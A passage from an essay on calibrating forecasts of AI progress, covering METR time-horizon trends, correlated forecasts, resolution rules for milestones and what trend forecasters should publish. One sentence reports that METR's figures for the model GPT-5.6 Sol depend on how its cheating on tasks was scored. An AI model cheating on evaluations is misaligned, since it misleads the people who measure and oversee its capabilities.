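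independent ones. With a correlation of 0.3, 29 forecasts are worth about 3. Adding more barely helps, because the total can never exceed 1/ρ, or 3.3, even with a thousand forecasts. A correlation of 0.02 would bring the requirement down to 68 forecasts.

Applying different methods to the same data adds little independent evidence for calibration. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared the errors of Moore's and Wright's laws and found that they usually had the same sign and a similar size. Two AI forecasts based on METR's chart would probably also miss in the same direction and by similar amounts. It would help more to add forecasts made in different years and of quantities that don't all depend on AI investment.

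The same study uses a check that gets more information from each forecast than counting hits, which treats a result just outside an 80% interval the same as one ten times further away. If a forecaster gives a full distribution, a grader can record the percentile at which each result fell. Over many forecasts, these percentiles should spread evenly from 0 to 100. If they cluster near both ends, the distributions were too narrow. If they cluster near one end, the forecasts were biased.

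### What can stand in for a one-time event

AGI will arrive at most once, so nobody can check whether it arrives in 30% of the cases where a forecaster gives it a 30% chance. Scoring forecasts of that one event gives little evidence of who forecasts well. If one forecaster gives AGI by the end of 2027 a 50% chance and another gives it 10%, its arrival would favour the first by a likelihood ratio of 5, and its absence would favour the second by only 1.8. Older predictions don't provide a track record to rely on either. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 predictions of AI's arrival, which found expert predictions "indistinguishable from non-expert predictions and past failed predictions".

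A one-time event can still have a well-supported probability if it depends only on quantities with a track record. Farmer and Lafond compared solar modules with an imaginary rival that cost a third as much in 2013 and on average never got cheaper. Solar's expected cost falls below the rival's in 2024. If the rival's cost were exactly constant, their formula would give solar about a 10% chance of being cheaper in 2018, 50% in 2024 and 72% in 2030. They tested the method behind these probabilities on thousands of forecasts.

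AGI isn't a level on a trend chart, so a forecast of it has to be split into a forecast of the trend and an assumption linking the trend to AGI. Suppose hindcasts support an 80% chance that time horizons reach one month by a certain date, and the forecaster gives a 40% chance that a one-month horizon would be enough to automate AI research. The combined probability is 32%. Accurate past forecasts of time horizons can support the 80%, but no number of them would test the 40%.

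Intermediate milestones can test parts of a trend forecast. Sarma and colleagues recommend forecasting tournaments on such milestones, though they caution that forecasters who do well on short, precise questions may do badly on long, vague ones. Each milestone needs a resolution rule that a stranger could apply. "AI completes multiweek software projects" lacks such a rule until someone specifies which projects count, what success rate is required, who judges, the deadline, and what happens if the test changes.

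*I underestimated AI capabilities again* revisits its author's forecast of the longest 50% time horizon at the end of 2026, which had a 20th percentile of about 15 hours, a median of 24 and an 80th percentile of about 40. Calibration needs short-term interval forecasts like this one, but they can easily become impossible to resolve. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable on its task suite, and almost the whole interval lies above that limit. METR's three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol, which depend on how it scored cheating, fall on both sides of the interval. A resolution rule would have to specify in advance how to score cheating and which measure to use if METR stopped updating its plot, as it did after May 2026.

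### What a trend forecast should publish

Readers can calibrate a forecast only if its author publishes the information needed to check it. Six items matter most, and current forecasters publish some of them.

1. The source and error of each input. METR releases its data and gives each horizon an interval. Lifland and Jurkovic gave ranges for most of their inputs and said which were guesses. Aschenbrenner gave sources and ranges but no probabilities for the ranges, so nobody can say whether a result outside one counts against him.

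2. The rules for including points. METR lists the models it counts as state-of-the-art, and *The Customer Is the Builder* states which ones it leaves out. An author should also give the version of the test, and say how figures from different versions were joined.

3. Rival curves, with weights. The 2025 timeline model did this most clearly, by giving each type of growth a probability. METR compared its exponential with a linear and a hyperbolic curve and, according to Ge and colleagues, discussed other alternatives only informally. Ge and colleagues don't say how likely they think their own S-curve is.

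4. Hindcast errors at several distances. *The Customer Is the Builder* fits METR's trend to models released before coding agents took off and compares it with the later ones, while warning that this can't validate the future path. Ho and colleagues report that a forecast of their capabilities index from September 2024 would have slightly underestimated progress. Each of these checks uses a single cut, which is too few to estimate coverage. The AI Futures Project checked its 2025 model against past data only after publishing it.

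5. The linking assumption, as a separate probability. Lifland and Jurkovic came close by stating the horizon they thought a superhuman coder needs, with a range. *The Customer Is the Builder* avoids the problem by stating that its dates are "not a forecast of product replacement".

6. The result that would lead the author to drop the forecast. Hardly anyone publishes this. Scher and Shah came near it with their rival predictions about catch-up progress.

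The formula for forecast errors can help a forecaster choose what result would show that the forecast was wrong. METR's horizons grew by about 0.6 OOMs a year between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and by 1.1 the year after, so a yearly shock of 0.3 OOMs is a reasonable guess. If a forecaster expects horizons to double every seven months and estimates both the rate and the size of the shocks from six yearly changes, the random-walk model still gives a 9% chance of no growth in the first year and about a 4% chance that the horizon is no higher after two. One flat year would therefore be weak grounds for abandoning the trend line, but two would be reasonable grounds. The forecaster could commit to calling the forecast wrong if no system released in the next two years beats today's best horizon on the same tasks.
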